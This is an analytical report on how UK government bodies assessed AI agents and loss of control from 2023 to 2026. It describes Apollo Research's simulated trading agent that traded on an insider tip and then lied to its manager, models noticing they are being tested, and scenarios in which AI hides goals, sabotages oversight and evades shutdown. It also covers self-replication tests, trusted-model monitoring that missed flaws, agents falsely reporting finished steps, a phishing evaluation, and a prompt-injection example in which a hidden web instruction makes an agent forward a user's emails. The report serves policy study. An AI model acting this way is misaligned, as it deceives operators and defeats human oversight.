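| Passive loss of control | One of two main routes | Described briefly, then set aside | Moved to a footnote and partly covered in a section on human autonomy |
| Requirements for active loss of control | Disposition and capabilities | Capabilities and their use | Capabilities, propensity and deployment environment |
| Capabilities listed | Three groups | Ten | Seven, as a selection |
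| Current systems | Some basic capabilities, not enough for significant risk | Not capable of undermining human control | No immediate risk of loss of control |

The treatment of passive loss of control has changed most. The *International AI Safety Report* explained that researchers had paid it much less attention, which is a reason to study it more and not a sign that it matters less. The 2026 edition discusses similar evidence, including a writing experiment with the same finding as that of Jakesch and colleagues, as a threat to individual autonomy. It presents the result as an example of people relying too much on machines, whereas DSIT had treated such a result as an early sign of AI's power to manipulate.

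The deployment environment, the requirement added in 2026, brings scaffolds into the analysis. Bengio and colleagues list three factors: how critical the systems around the AI are, what access the AI has (for example to the internet or cloud computing), and what it has permission to do, such as run code or make payments. A scaffold provides much of this access, so the same model could be harmless as a customer service chatbot and much riskier in an agent with a company's passwords. Officials can also regulate access and permissions without first settling whether models have goals.

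Both editions are cautious about present danger. The 2025 experts noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse, so even a permanent loss of control need not be a catastrophe. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents still consistently failed on longer tasks, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They knew of at least one laboratory study in which a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. Air and colleagues published much stronger results on self-copying later that year, so this part of the assessment was soon out of date.

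Sir Ken McCallum, the Director General of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, also raised loss of control in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025. The House of Lords Library quotes him on the need to think ahead about autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as broadly a technological optimist. He added that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". McCallum was describing active loss of control, and like DSIT he placed it in the future. He did not estimate its likelihood.

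His words prompted Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, to ask in the House of Lords what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate on 8 January 2026 described the passive and active routes and reported that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control. It quoted Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, as saying that the risk "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". The AI Security Institute had one team working on controlling AI systems and another on aligning them. But the UK still had no law specific to AI, and the government had not said when it would introduce one.

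Some other governments now have rules that cover loss of control. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority.

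These rules depend on a shared definition of loss of control, and people have not yet agreed on one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reports that neither the literature on AI nor other safety-critical industries offer a common definition clear enough to act on. RAND, an American research organisation that the British government commissioned to study the question, recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on one. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop and its operator shuts it down an hour later, a developer could reasonably report either a loss of control or a software fault.

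## What did the Government Office for Science and the security assessment expect of agents?

The UK government published two annexes with its discussion paper in October 2023. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) looked ahead as far as 2030 and gave agents a large role in several of its scenarios. In Annex B, officials assessed threats to safety and security up to 2025 and did not mention AI agents.

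### AutoGPT and the six missing advances

GO-Science treated agents as a very recent development. In the UK government's Annex A, it wrote that over the previous 18 months the release of foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) had encouraged people to build more autonomous systems. Its best-known examples were AutoGPT and LangChain, though LangChain only helps people build such systems.

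GO-Science's only example of an agent finishing a job came from a blog post about someone who asked AutoGPT to build an app. According to the post, the program worked out what software and content it needed, got access to the tools, wrote the code, tested it and reviewed the results, asking and answering its own questions until the app was complete. GO-Science called the blog unverified and noted that other users had found AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop of questions and answers.

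Both reports could be true. If AutoGPT finished such a job one time in twenty, one user would report success and nineteen would complain about loops. Only repeated trials could have shown how often it worked, and GO-Science cited none. ARC Evals released its tests of agents in August 2023, while GO-Science was still consulting experts, but the footnotes to Annex A do not include them. The footnotes on AutoGPT's performance lead only to the blog post and an article titled "Auto-GPT Unmasked".

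GO-Science concluded that agents had a small range of abilities and could not correct themselves, and that better ones would need substantial research. It listed six advances:

- better infrastructure and platforms
- better connections to tools on the internet
- greater accuracy
- better planning
- a functional memory
- self-correction.

The first two concern the software around the model, which outsiders can improve. But the agent that kept reopening a train company's home page mainly lacked the last two, so better connections to the internet would not have stopped it from opening the wrong page.

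The shorter list in GO-Science's executive summary added reasoning and left out the two items about surrounding software. A minister who read only the summary could have concluded that capable agents would require better models, whereas DSIT had stressed in the discussion paper how much a scaffold could add to an existing model.

The two passages also differ by one important word. In the summary, GO-Science wrote that agents needed these advances to do more than basic tasks "without human oversight", which means that people could not leave an agent alone with a difficult job. In paragraph 128 it wrote "with human oversight". That is a much lower estimate of agents' abilities, because it means they could not do difficult jobs even with someone watching.

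The word "with" is probably a slip, because both passages are about "truly autonomous" agents and the paper's glossary defines autonomy as acting without direct human oversight. The summary agrees with GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a longer report from the same project, in which the office wrote that agents could "only independently carry out relatively basic tasks".

### A wide range of experts

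The people GO-Science consulted disagreed a great deal. In Annex A, the UK government thanked Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis, Connor Leahy of the AI safety company Conjecture, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It also thanked university researchers such as Jack Stilgoe, Shannon Vallor, Michael Wooldridge and Stefano Albrecht, a member of a research group on autonomous agents at the University of Edinburgh. Officials from the intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre also contributed.

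When GO-Science asked when an early form of artificial general intelligence might arrive, the answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. GO-Science pointed out that many experts who predicted an early arrival had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not examine the models' inner workings.

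This disagreement helps to explain the paper's caution. GO-Science could hardly give one date for capable agents and still represent all these people fairly, and it gave none. It reported a debate on most questions and used scenarios to cover the range of answers. The evidence was also thin and new. The consultation began in April 2023, within weeks of AutoGPT's announcement, so even the best-informed expert had only a few months' experience of such programs. GO-Science warned that many of its references were preprints, which other researchers had not yet reviewed, and admitted that it had often given contributors "unreasonable deadlines".

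Because of this caution, a reader learns what each camp believed but seldom which had the better argument. GO-Science took a clearer position on forecasting, warning that numerical forecasts might miss what people could achieve by combining AI systems. Davidson and colleagues later made a similar point about improvements such as scaffolds.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

GO-Science used "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose such a threat if misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts thought such an outcome very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it.

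Like DSIT, GO-Science thought that a system would first need some control over weapons, financial systems or the like, and would then have to defeat every countermeasure. In Annex A, the UK government described three pathways that researchers had proposed:

- **Misalignment.** A highly agentic system that can improve itself pursues its goal in a way that harms people, who cannot correct it or switch it off.
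- **Single point of failure.** One company gets so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, or other models that do so depend on it. These systems then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Over-reliance.** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on something they do not fully understand.

Only the first pathway requires an agent that pursues a goal against people's interests. The other two could happen with systems that do exactly what their owners ask until they malfunction.

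Experts thought five capabilities would make an existential threat more likely. The first was agency and autonomy, and the second was the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, for example by self-replication. The others were cooperation with other highly capable AI systems, self-improvement, and situational awareness, which is a system's ability to recognise its own circumstances. GO-Science's example of situational awareness was a model that behaves differently during training and after release, so that testers miss its harmful traits.

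Experts disagreed about whether these abilities could emerge as models grew or would appear only if people designed them. The answer affects regulation because a government can forbid a company to build a program that copies itself, but a ban is less useful against an ability that nobody intended. GO-Science also noted that researchers had no agreed way to measure any of the five abilities.

It proposed five kinds of technical measure:

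- making a model's decisions easier to understand
- aligning models with human values, and defining metrics so that people can monitor the result
- considering carefully which tools a model can use
- installing tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down
- preventing models from evading their limits, or building in a reliable off switch.

Controlling access to tools is the most practical of these measures for agents. A scaffold that has no command for sending email cannot send any, whatever the model writes. The off switch was the most disputed, because experts disagreed about whether models would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown, and therefore about whether developers could build a reliable one.

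GO-Science also suggested that governments could require companies to report large training runs and to assess containment and shutdown systems. The assessments would suit agents better, because reports on training runs do not cover new scaffolds.

The finding that the evidence cannot rule out an existential risk is weak, because it would hold whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million. The executive summary makes the finding harder to interpret. In it, GO-Science wrote that many experts saw the threat as "highly unlikely", and the intelligence analysts' scale at the end of the paper defines that phrase as a chance of 10% to 20%.

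The experts almost certainly meant something lower, since the main text has "very low likelihood" instead. GO-Science was probably using the words in their everyday sense, but an official used to reading intelligence reports could have concluded that even the sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or more.

GO-Science wrote that measures against today's risks would probably help with some future ones, and that it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable dangers at the expense of clear, near-term ones. It did not ask ministers to put the threat from autonomous agents first.

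### Agents in the scenarios for 2030

GO-Science then developed five scenarios for 2030. It began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It gave each heading two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

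GO-Science called a scenario plausible if the experts generally felt it could happen, so the scenarios are not predictions. All five are fairly bleak because GO-Science left out any new British policy, so that officials could test their own ideas against each future.

Annex A contains short versions, with a promise of a fuller report "shortly". The fuller report's cover is dated January 2024, but it apparently came out much later. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote that the first set appeared in April 2025, in her foreword to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an updated set with a similar title. GO-Science's web edition is dated 28 April 2025, which supports this, although that is the date of an update. If April 2025 is right, as seems likely, most readers first saw a list of possible turning points for 2025 when a third of the year had passed.

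Three of the scenarios depend on how well agents work. Of the other two, one is mainly about job losses and the other is mainly about criminals using many moderately capable systems.

| | Scenario 1: Unpredictable Advanced AI | Scenario 4: Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Scenario 5: AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the breakthrough | Open-source developers | One large technology company | Nobody |
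| Agents in 2030 | Carry out long, complex tasks and learn to use new software | Work on one task for days or weeks and set their own sub-goals | Semi-autonomous, and used only by those who have overcome practical barriers |
| Imagined turning points in 2025 | A shortage of advanced chips pushes open-source researchers towards systems that need less computing power | A breakthrough in model design, and a medical discovery that wins over the public | Investors withdraw, causing a brief financial crisis |

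In Scenario 1, open-source developers make a breakthrough in the late 2020s by combining several narrow AI systems and software tools into highly autonomous agents. The agents put their goal ahead of everything else, so they sometimes pirate software or take over other people's data and computing power to finish a job. Most users try to prevent this, but some have accidents and others use the agents to do harm. The big companies catch up within weeks, but by then anyone can get the software.

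In the scenario, attacks on public services and infrastructure become more frequent and severe, and by 2030 intelligence agencies learn that terrorists are using the agents to develop biological weapons. Scientists use the same agents to find new vaccines and materials for storing energy. GO-Science concluded that laws might have to cover anyone who adapts or uses such software, as well as its developer. Officials would also need ways to track or shut down a model after its release.

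In the workshops, experts judged that very capable AI fitted best with tight control by large companies, which had the money and computing power to build it. They thought open access fitted best with slower progress, which would give smaller developers time to catch up. The scenario about open-source agents, which combined very capable AI with open access, therefore tested officials against a future that the experts considered less natural.

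In Scenario 4, a company announces what it calls artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it normally behaves this way or is behaving well because it recognises a test. Some researchers also fear that it could evade its restrictions and improve its own code. By this time, people and businesses depend on AI, and GO-Science asked how anyone could pause such a system to deal with a safety problem. It recommended that developers work out well in advance how to recall and contain a model. Some of the experts thought this scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

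In Scenario 5, the six advances largely do not happen. AI systems still make factual mistakes and struggle with multi-step tasks, so people have to supervise them closely. Many businesses give up on them, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing.

### How do the scenarios compare with 2026?

Later events show whether GO-Science's scenarios prepared officials for the right range of possibilities, even though a scenario cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. The main surprise about agents was how quickly they developed.

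By June 2026, GO-Science was describing systems that had changed from "passive chatbots" into increasingly autonomous agents able to carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention. It cited figures from METR, formerly ARC Evals, showing that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three months. GO-Science cautioned that the measure covers only software tasks, at partial reliability, so it does not show that agents can do other jobs equally well. Even so, agents had become useful several years before the late-2020s breakthrough in Scenario 1.

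They also came from a different source, the large companies that still dominated the development of the most capable AI in 2026, as the experts in the workshops would have expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that it had trained, in GO-Science's words, "at a fraction of the cost" of its Western competitors, and China went on to lead in models that anyone can download. This resembles the turn towards cheaper systems in Scenario 1, but a company made the system, not a loose community of volunteers.

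GO-Science still treated the misuse in Scenario 1 as possible by 2030. In "Open Frontier", the second of the 2026 scenarios, capable open models are hard to monitor, and users can easily remove their safeguards by fine-tuning. Criminals and hostile states launch frequent cyber attacks, and offence generally outpaces defence.

Unlike in Scenario 1, this happens without a sudden breakthrough. AI progress slows after 2028, and the leading companies' closed models still drive the most advanced research, so attackers do not need open models to be the best in the world. Officials who worried only about open models overtaking those companies would miss this threat.

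The central worry in Scenario 4 has begun to come true without any announcement of artificial general intelligence, because some models already produce text during tests about the possibility that they are being tested.

A model that says it may be being tested might still behave exactly as it would otherwise, so the remark is not evidence of deception, but it does weaken the test. Suppose evaluators run a model 100 times and it suspects nothing in only ten of the runs. If it would misbehave in 3% of the cases where it suspects nothing, there is a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that those ten runs will show no misbehaviour. The other 90 runs show how the model acts when it thinks it may be being tested. GO-Science had asked how officials could trust test results in that situation, and they now need an answer several years earlier than the scenario supposed.

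Scenario 5 has proved the least accurate. It described a collapse in investment in 2025, but the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and weekly users of ChatGPT rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million by late 2025. Two of GO-Science's new scenarios still include a slump, with the market falling in 2028.

GO-Science's expectations had changed considerably by its 2026 update. In 2023, the lowest outcome on its capability scale was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight, and the highest was an early general intelligence that could set its own goals. On that scale, autonomy and general ability rose together, so there was no obvious place for a system that works alone for hours on software but still fails at things people find easy. On the new scale, even the lowest outcome for 2030 is a system that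 can automate many digital tasks. In the slowest of the new scenarios, many office workers spend their day managing several agents.

In the slow scenarios for 2030, some of the six missing advances are still only partly complete. Agents plan, delegate and check each other's work, but still struggle to retain skills they learn after release. GO-Science apparently considered planning and self-correction much closer to being solved than memory.

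GO-Science's new scenarios were also more explicit about loss of control. In Scenario 4 of the original set, people only suspect that the system may be hiding something. In "Take-Off", the fifth new scenario, the leading system has acquired its own goals during training, hides them, and covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. More surprisingly, operators also occasionally lose control of agents in "Open Frontier", where progress is slower, and those agents then gather resources and evade shutdown. GO-Science listed AI systems operating outside human control among the dangers that could cause significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements".

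In 2023, GO-Science could not rule out an existential threat from AI. In 2026, it found that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. The newer wording is more direct, but GO-Science still did not estimate how likely any scenario was.

### The security assessment to 2025

The second annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, was much shorter and looked less far ahead. It covered "generative AI", which it defined as systems that can create new content. This definition partly explains why agents are missing, because a model can create content without being given tools. The word "autonomy" occurs once, in the definition of safety and security, where it refers to the autonomy of people.

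The officials also defined a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent". The actors they discussed were criminals, terrorists, political activists and people acting alone. The officials allowed for accidents, unpredictable systems and over-reliance on AI suppliers, but did not consider a system that pursues a goal against its operator's wishes.

The security assessment's main conclusion was that by 2025 generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". It would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats, and digital risks such as cyber attacks, fraud and impersonation would be the most likely and the most serious. According to the assessment, unanticipated threats would also "almost certainly" emerge, which on the scale that intelligence analysts use means a probability of at least 95%.

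The conclusion seems to have held up. The most serious change GO-Science reported for 2025 was a company's finding that its systems "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse", meaning they gave more help to people who already wanted to do harm. The clearest candidate for a wholly new risk was an agent that spreads by itself, and AISI had not seen any model attempt this spontaneously by late 2025.

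Agents complicate the distinction between amplifying a risk and creating one. Annex B includes "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and describes it as a way of hijacking the model's output. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger, a chatbot that reads the page might repeat the instruction or give a strange answer. An agent with access to the user's email might forward the messages, because its output includes commands that a scaffold carries out.

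Attackers have long tried to steal private letters, but this method works only when a program can act and is also given text from strangers to read. The officials recognised that building generative AI into critical systems would open a new "attack surface", meaning more places for an attacker to get in. But their analysis did not include agents, so they had no reason to say that the danger grows with each tool a model can use.

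The officials came closest to the subject when they judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On the same scale, "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, so they still saw a considerable chance that it would. The self-copying tests by Air and colleagues suggest that the officials were right about 2025, because the best model released that year usually failed even against deliberately vulnerable computers. The first model that usually succeeded came out in February 2026.

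## What did the Frontier AI Taskforce test, and what did it show ministers?

The Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside DSIT, was preparing to show AI agents to ministers while other British officials were writing a security assessment that left agents out. It opened the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023 with a series of short demonstrations. One was about an AI agent working in a simulated company that bought shares on an illegal tip and then denied having used it. Outside organisations had done most of the research on agents, and the Taskforce published very little about its own work before the summit.

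### A research team inside government

The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced the Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ian Hogarth became chair in June and reported to both of them. In September he described the mission as building a team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April, was the only frontier AI researcher among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants at the time.

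Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director. Yarin Gal, who heads a machine learning group at Oxford, joined as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research for the summit. Hogarth wrote that recruiting leading researchers was the hardest part of the job, because the government could not match what companies paid. He tracked progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI research.

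| Date | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | None reported |
| September 2023 | More than 50 years | 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years | 11 |
| Early 2024 | 168 years | More than 20 |

The last row comes from Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, who wrote that the team had 23 technical researchers by then. If both figures cover the same people, they averaged about seven years' experience. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, so Hogarth was presumably including research on earlier kinds of AI. The total shows how fast the Taskforce hired people, not how many tests they ran.

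### Partners and promises before the summit

The Taskforce had few staff at first, so it relied on partners. In September Hogarth announced that it would work with ARC Evals to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. He did not define the phrase, but he probably meant abilities that the next models might have, since he mentioned that ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for autonomous replication before their release.

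Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had a less clearly defined role. In September the Taskforce was only "engaging with" its staff, and by the end of October Hogarth had listed it as a partner without describing its project. He announced a partnership with Apollo Research on 30 October. Apollo tests whether models deceive people, and it had already been helping the Taskforce understand "potential loss of human control over AI systems". The other partners mostly worked on subjects such as cyber security, biological risks and the social effects of AI.

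The Taskforce also needed access to the companies' models. In June Sunak had announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, TIME). In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had already committed to "deep model access". But at the end of October, more than four months after Sunak's announcement, Hogarth was still working with them "to secure" it, which suggests that the Taskforce did not yet have all the access it wanted.

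In his two progress reports, Hogarth did not mention AI agents, give any test results, or say which models the team had tested or how. DSIT's discussion paper, published a few days before the second report, relied on outside researchers for its evidence on agents. Before the summit, readers could learn that the Taskforce was studying loss of control, and with whom, but not what it had found.

### The demonstrations of 1 November

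In the second progress report, Hogarth promised ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. He hoped they would persuade governments to act together before companies released more capable systems.

AISI, the Taskforce's successor, published the fullest account of this work in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), three months after the summit. It wrote that some of the work came from partners and some from inside government. It stressed that the purpose was to show a broad audience the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research".

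None of the work AISI described on misuse and societal harm involved agents. Experts at the security company Trail of Bits assessed how much language models might help a novice with a cyber attack. AISI's staff found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. They also found that a model advised a teenager with affluent parents to become a diplomat 93% of the time, and an otherwise identical teenager with less affluent parents 13% of the time. AISI gave no separate summary of the session on unpredictable progress.

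Agents appeared in the session on loss of control, for which AISI summarised three pieces of work by partners:

| Subject | Partner | Was it an agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a student's login details by email | METR (formerly ARC Evals) | Yes | The agent made a plan and drafted the email but did not finish the job |
| Trading shares on an inside tip | Apollo Research | Yes | The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time |
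| Finding flaws hidden in computer code | Redwood Research | No, one model checked another's work | The checking model missed about half of the flaws |

The email demonstration used the phishing task from the ARC Evals report. In the attempt that AISI described, the agent researched the right student and wrote an email asking for his password, but failed to complete all the steps for setting up an email account and a fake university website. In the attempt that ARC Evals described at length, the agent went wrong at an earlier step by researching somebody else with the same name. AISI may have picked another attempt because it went better, or it may have drawn on METR's unpublished work, some of which was also in the demonstration. Like ARC Evals, AISI concluded that agents got stuck, failed to complete chains of actions and did not do well enough to fool people.

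If AI agents became better than their supervisors at some kinds of work, one way to supervise them would be to have a weaker but more trusted model check what they do. Redwood Research tested this approach by having a highly capable model write code with deliberate security flaws and asking a less capable model to find them.

A checker that misses half of all flaws is poor if a single flaw can do serious damage, but less alarming if operators can withdraw a model the first time they catch a flaw, because the checker would miss three flaws in a row only about one time in eight (0.5³). AISI called the experiment a simple proof of concept, but described current oversight methods as "insufficient" in the heading above it. One experiment in an artificial setting cannot support such a general claim.

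### The trading agent

Apollo Research, the BBC and a later account by AISI all confirm that the trading agent was part of the summit. Apollo's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the date as 1 November and the audience as leaders from government, civil society and AI companies. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* reports that members of the Taskforce gave the demonstration, but that Apollo had carried out the project.

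Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo wrote up the study. They gave GPT-4 the role of a trader managing a portfolio for a fictional company. It could make trades, send emails and write its reasoning in a notepad that the other characters could not see. The simulation went roughly as follows:

1. Employees told the agent that insider trading, which means trading on confidential company information, is illegal. The agent acknowledged that it should not do it.
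2. Messages arrived warning that the company was in financial trouble and needed better results.
3. A colleague passed on a confidential tip that another company was about to announce a merger, which would push up its share price.
4. The agent chose whether to buy the shares.
5. A manager asked the agent about the trade, including whether it had known about the merger beforehand.

The agent bought the shares in 70% of runs, according to AISI. In one run it wrote that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk", the BBC reported. When the manager asked about inside information, the agent frequently denied having it, and wrote in its notepad that it was better not to admit to insider trading. AISI gave no figure for these denials, but the agent cannot have both traded and lied about it in more than 70% of runs. Apollo Research reported that the model "even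 doubles down" when asked directly about the trade.

Nobody told the agent to lie. The researchers varied the pressure it was under and its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging illegal trading. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the trade was more likely under some instructions than others. A company that deployed such an agent could therefore probably make the behaviour rarer by choosing its instructions carefully, but the agent might still disobey them.

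### What can a staged simulation show?

The study shows that GPT-4 could break a rule it had just acknowledged and then conceal the breach, without being told to do either. The researchers called this an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely such behaviour was in practice. AISI repeated this caveat in February 2024.

The 70% figure comes from many runs of one simulated situation, which the researchers wrote to include a tip, a reason to use it and a question about it afterwards. If one real assignment in a thousand combined all three, and the agent behaved as it did in the simulation, it would trade illegally in about seven assignments out of ten thousand. Nobody knows how often real assignments combine all three.

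Hobbhahn told the BBC that his team had to search for a scenario that produced this behaviour, which he found "a little bit soothing". He called the deception "more of an accident" than a plot, and "not consistent or strategic in any sense". But Apollo wrote in its announcement that the behaviour occurred "consistently". Both can be true, because the model behaved in much the same way each time the researchers ran this scenario but did not go on deceiving people in other situations.

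Researchers have since argued about how much such simulations reveal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised the kind of study that the Taskforce had shown to ministers. It compared research on deceptive AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, which failed partly because researchers unknowingly cued the animals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which the Taskforce had become.

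Summerfield and colleagues mainly object that a model in a role-playing scenario may be following conflicting instructions. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better, it may waver between the two. Nobody would find this alarming, but the same wavering sounds sinister when the choice is between obeying the law and saving a company. They also compare the model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not show how the actor would behave off stage.

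They also objected to describing models as if they had human motives. For example, Hogg (2023) reported in the Fortune article *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that the agent acted "because it thought the risk was worth it". The evidence for this is what the model wrote in its notepad, and researchers disagree about whether such text reflects how a model arrives at its actions.

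Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade illegally and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade illegally and then deny it, although it has no intent to deceive. GPT-4 also chooses its words partly at random, so a single transcript in which it lies proves little about intent. A rate of 70% is hard to attribute to chance, but it shows only that the model tends to act this way, not why.

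Shkolnikov adds that the role and the goal came from the researchers' prompt, not from the model. This hardly matters to a company thinking of deploying such an agent, because the company would also give it a role and a goal, and might put it under pressure to make money. An agent that hides illegal trades in those conditions is dangerous whatever the reason. The point matters more for DSIT's argument about active loss of control, which depends partly on systems acquiring goals that nobody intended. The trading agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, by means its employer had forbidden. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent may pursue an assigned goal dishonestly, but weak evidence that it would develop a goal of its own.

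The demonstration also shows little about whether the deception would have worked. The agent only had to write a false sentence, and a real manager could have compared the date of the trade with the date of the announcement. Hobbhahn thought that current models could not yet deceive people "in any meaningful way", but that the models that worried him were not far off.

It is unclear how much of this the audience at Bletchley heard. If the presenters kept to ten minutes and covered all three pieces of research, they had about three minutes for each. A week later, the government told Parliament that attendees, "informed by demonstrations" and the discussion paper, had learned of the "impact and urgency" of the main risks (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The statement included none of the caveats about the demonstrations.

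### From the Taskforce to the AI Safety Institute

Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute during the summit. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, if the institute still needed it. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or be responsible for companies' decisions to release their models.

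In its launch paper for the AI Safety Institute, the UK government made loss of control one of four testing priorities, alongside dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, and the safety and security of systems. Staff would test whether AI systems could deceive their operators, replicate autonomously or adapt to human attempts to intervene, and might also track whether people could use AI to create more powerful AI. ARC Evals and Apollo had been working on these subjects. In the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials called complete loss of control "the most unlikely but extreme risk".

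The launch paper also mentioned a gap between what systems can do and what evaluators find. DSIT had made a similar argument about scaffolds in October. The institute now had the job of closing the gap, but the government said only that the institute's researchers "may work to" address it.

By February 2024, "autonomous systems" had replaced "loss of control" as the name of the testing area. AISI defined agents as systems that can make longer-term plans, "operate semi-autonomously" and use tools such as web browsers. This definition described programs like AutoGPT, which asked for permission by default, better than DSIT's October 2023 description of agents as autonomous.

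AISI chose which models to test by estimating their risk from the computing power used to train them and the number of people likely to have access. Neither measure would single out an old model with a much better scaffold. AISI acknowledged that both measures were rough and intended to develop better ones.

It also kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. This is a sensible precaution, since a company that knew the tasks could train its model to pass them, but it prevents outsiders from checking the work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of catastrophic AI risk, had welcomed the institute in a comment that Hogarth quoted, hoping it would bring "hard data" to a field full of "methodologically dubious studies". Confidential tests would not give readers outside government that data.

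### The first published tests of agents

AISI (2024) published its first results on 20 May 2024, from tests it ran in April on five models already on sale. It identified the models only by colour. It tested three of them, Purple, Blue and Green, as agents, using a scaffold that let them run code, enter commands on a computer and edit files. To check that the scaffold was good enough, AISI tried it on the GAIA questions, where it scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best scaffold then available.

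AISI sorted the tasks by how long an expert human software engineer would need.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a human expert | Less than 1 hour | Over 4 hours, up to 20 |
| Example | Fixing a problem on a computer running Linux | Building a web application |
| Attempts at each version of a task | 10 | 5 |
| Text limit per attempt, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 300,000 | 10 million |
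| Purple and Blue models | Completed 20–40% | Completed none |
| Green model | Completed less than 10% | Not tested |

On the short tasks, the agents often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On the long tasks, they made good initial plans but did not test their work enough or correct their early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing steps that they had not. ARC Evals had described much the same failures nine months earlier. DSIT's October 2023 judgement that agents struggled with most tasks still held for the models on sale in April 2024.

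The repeated attempts made these results more reliable than those of ARC Evals. The test was weaker for the long tasks, because an agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all five attempts about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The text limits may also have lowered the agents' performance. AISI reported in 2026 that raising limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears.

The exercise covered only part of what the government had promised in November. AISI had tested whether agents could do software jobs, but had not published anything on whether they could deceive their operators or replicate. It published RepliBench, its set of replication tests, in April 2025, almost eighteen months after the summit.

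By then, the institute's interest in agents had grown and shifted. In the *Fourth progress report* (2024), which AISI issued with its first results, the section on future work is headed "What's next? Maybe agents". Hogarth thought that the next models might be accurate enough to make agents truly capable, but was unsure what they would be able to do by the end of 2025. He was mainly concerned that agents would help criminals carry out attacks, whereas earlier models had only given them information. He did not discuss agents escaping human control.

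### Did the companies give access?

On the second day of the summit, ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined 11 governments (counting the European Union) in a statement on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, but the statement did not commit any company to hand over a model. It gave each government a role in the external testing of models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so the statement gave Britain no clear claim on their models.

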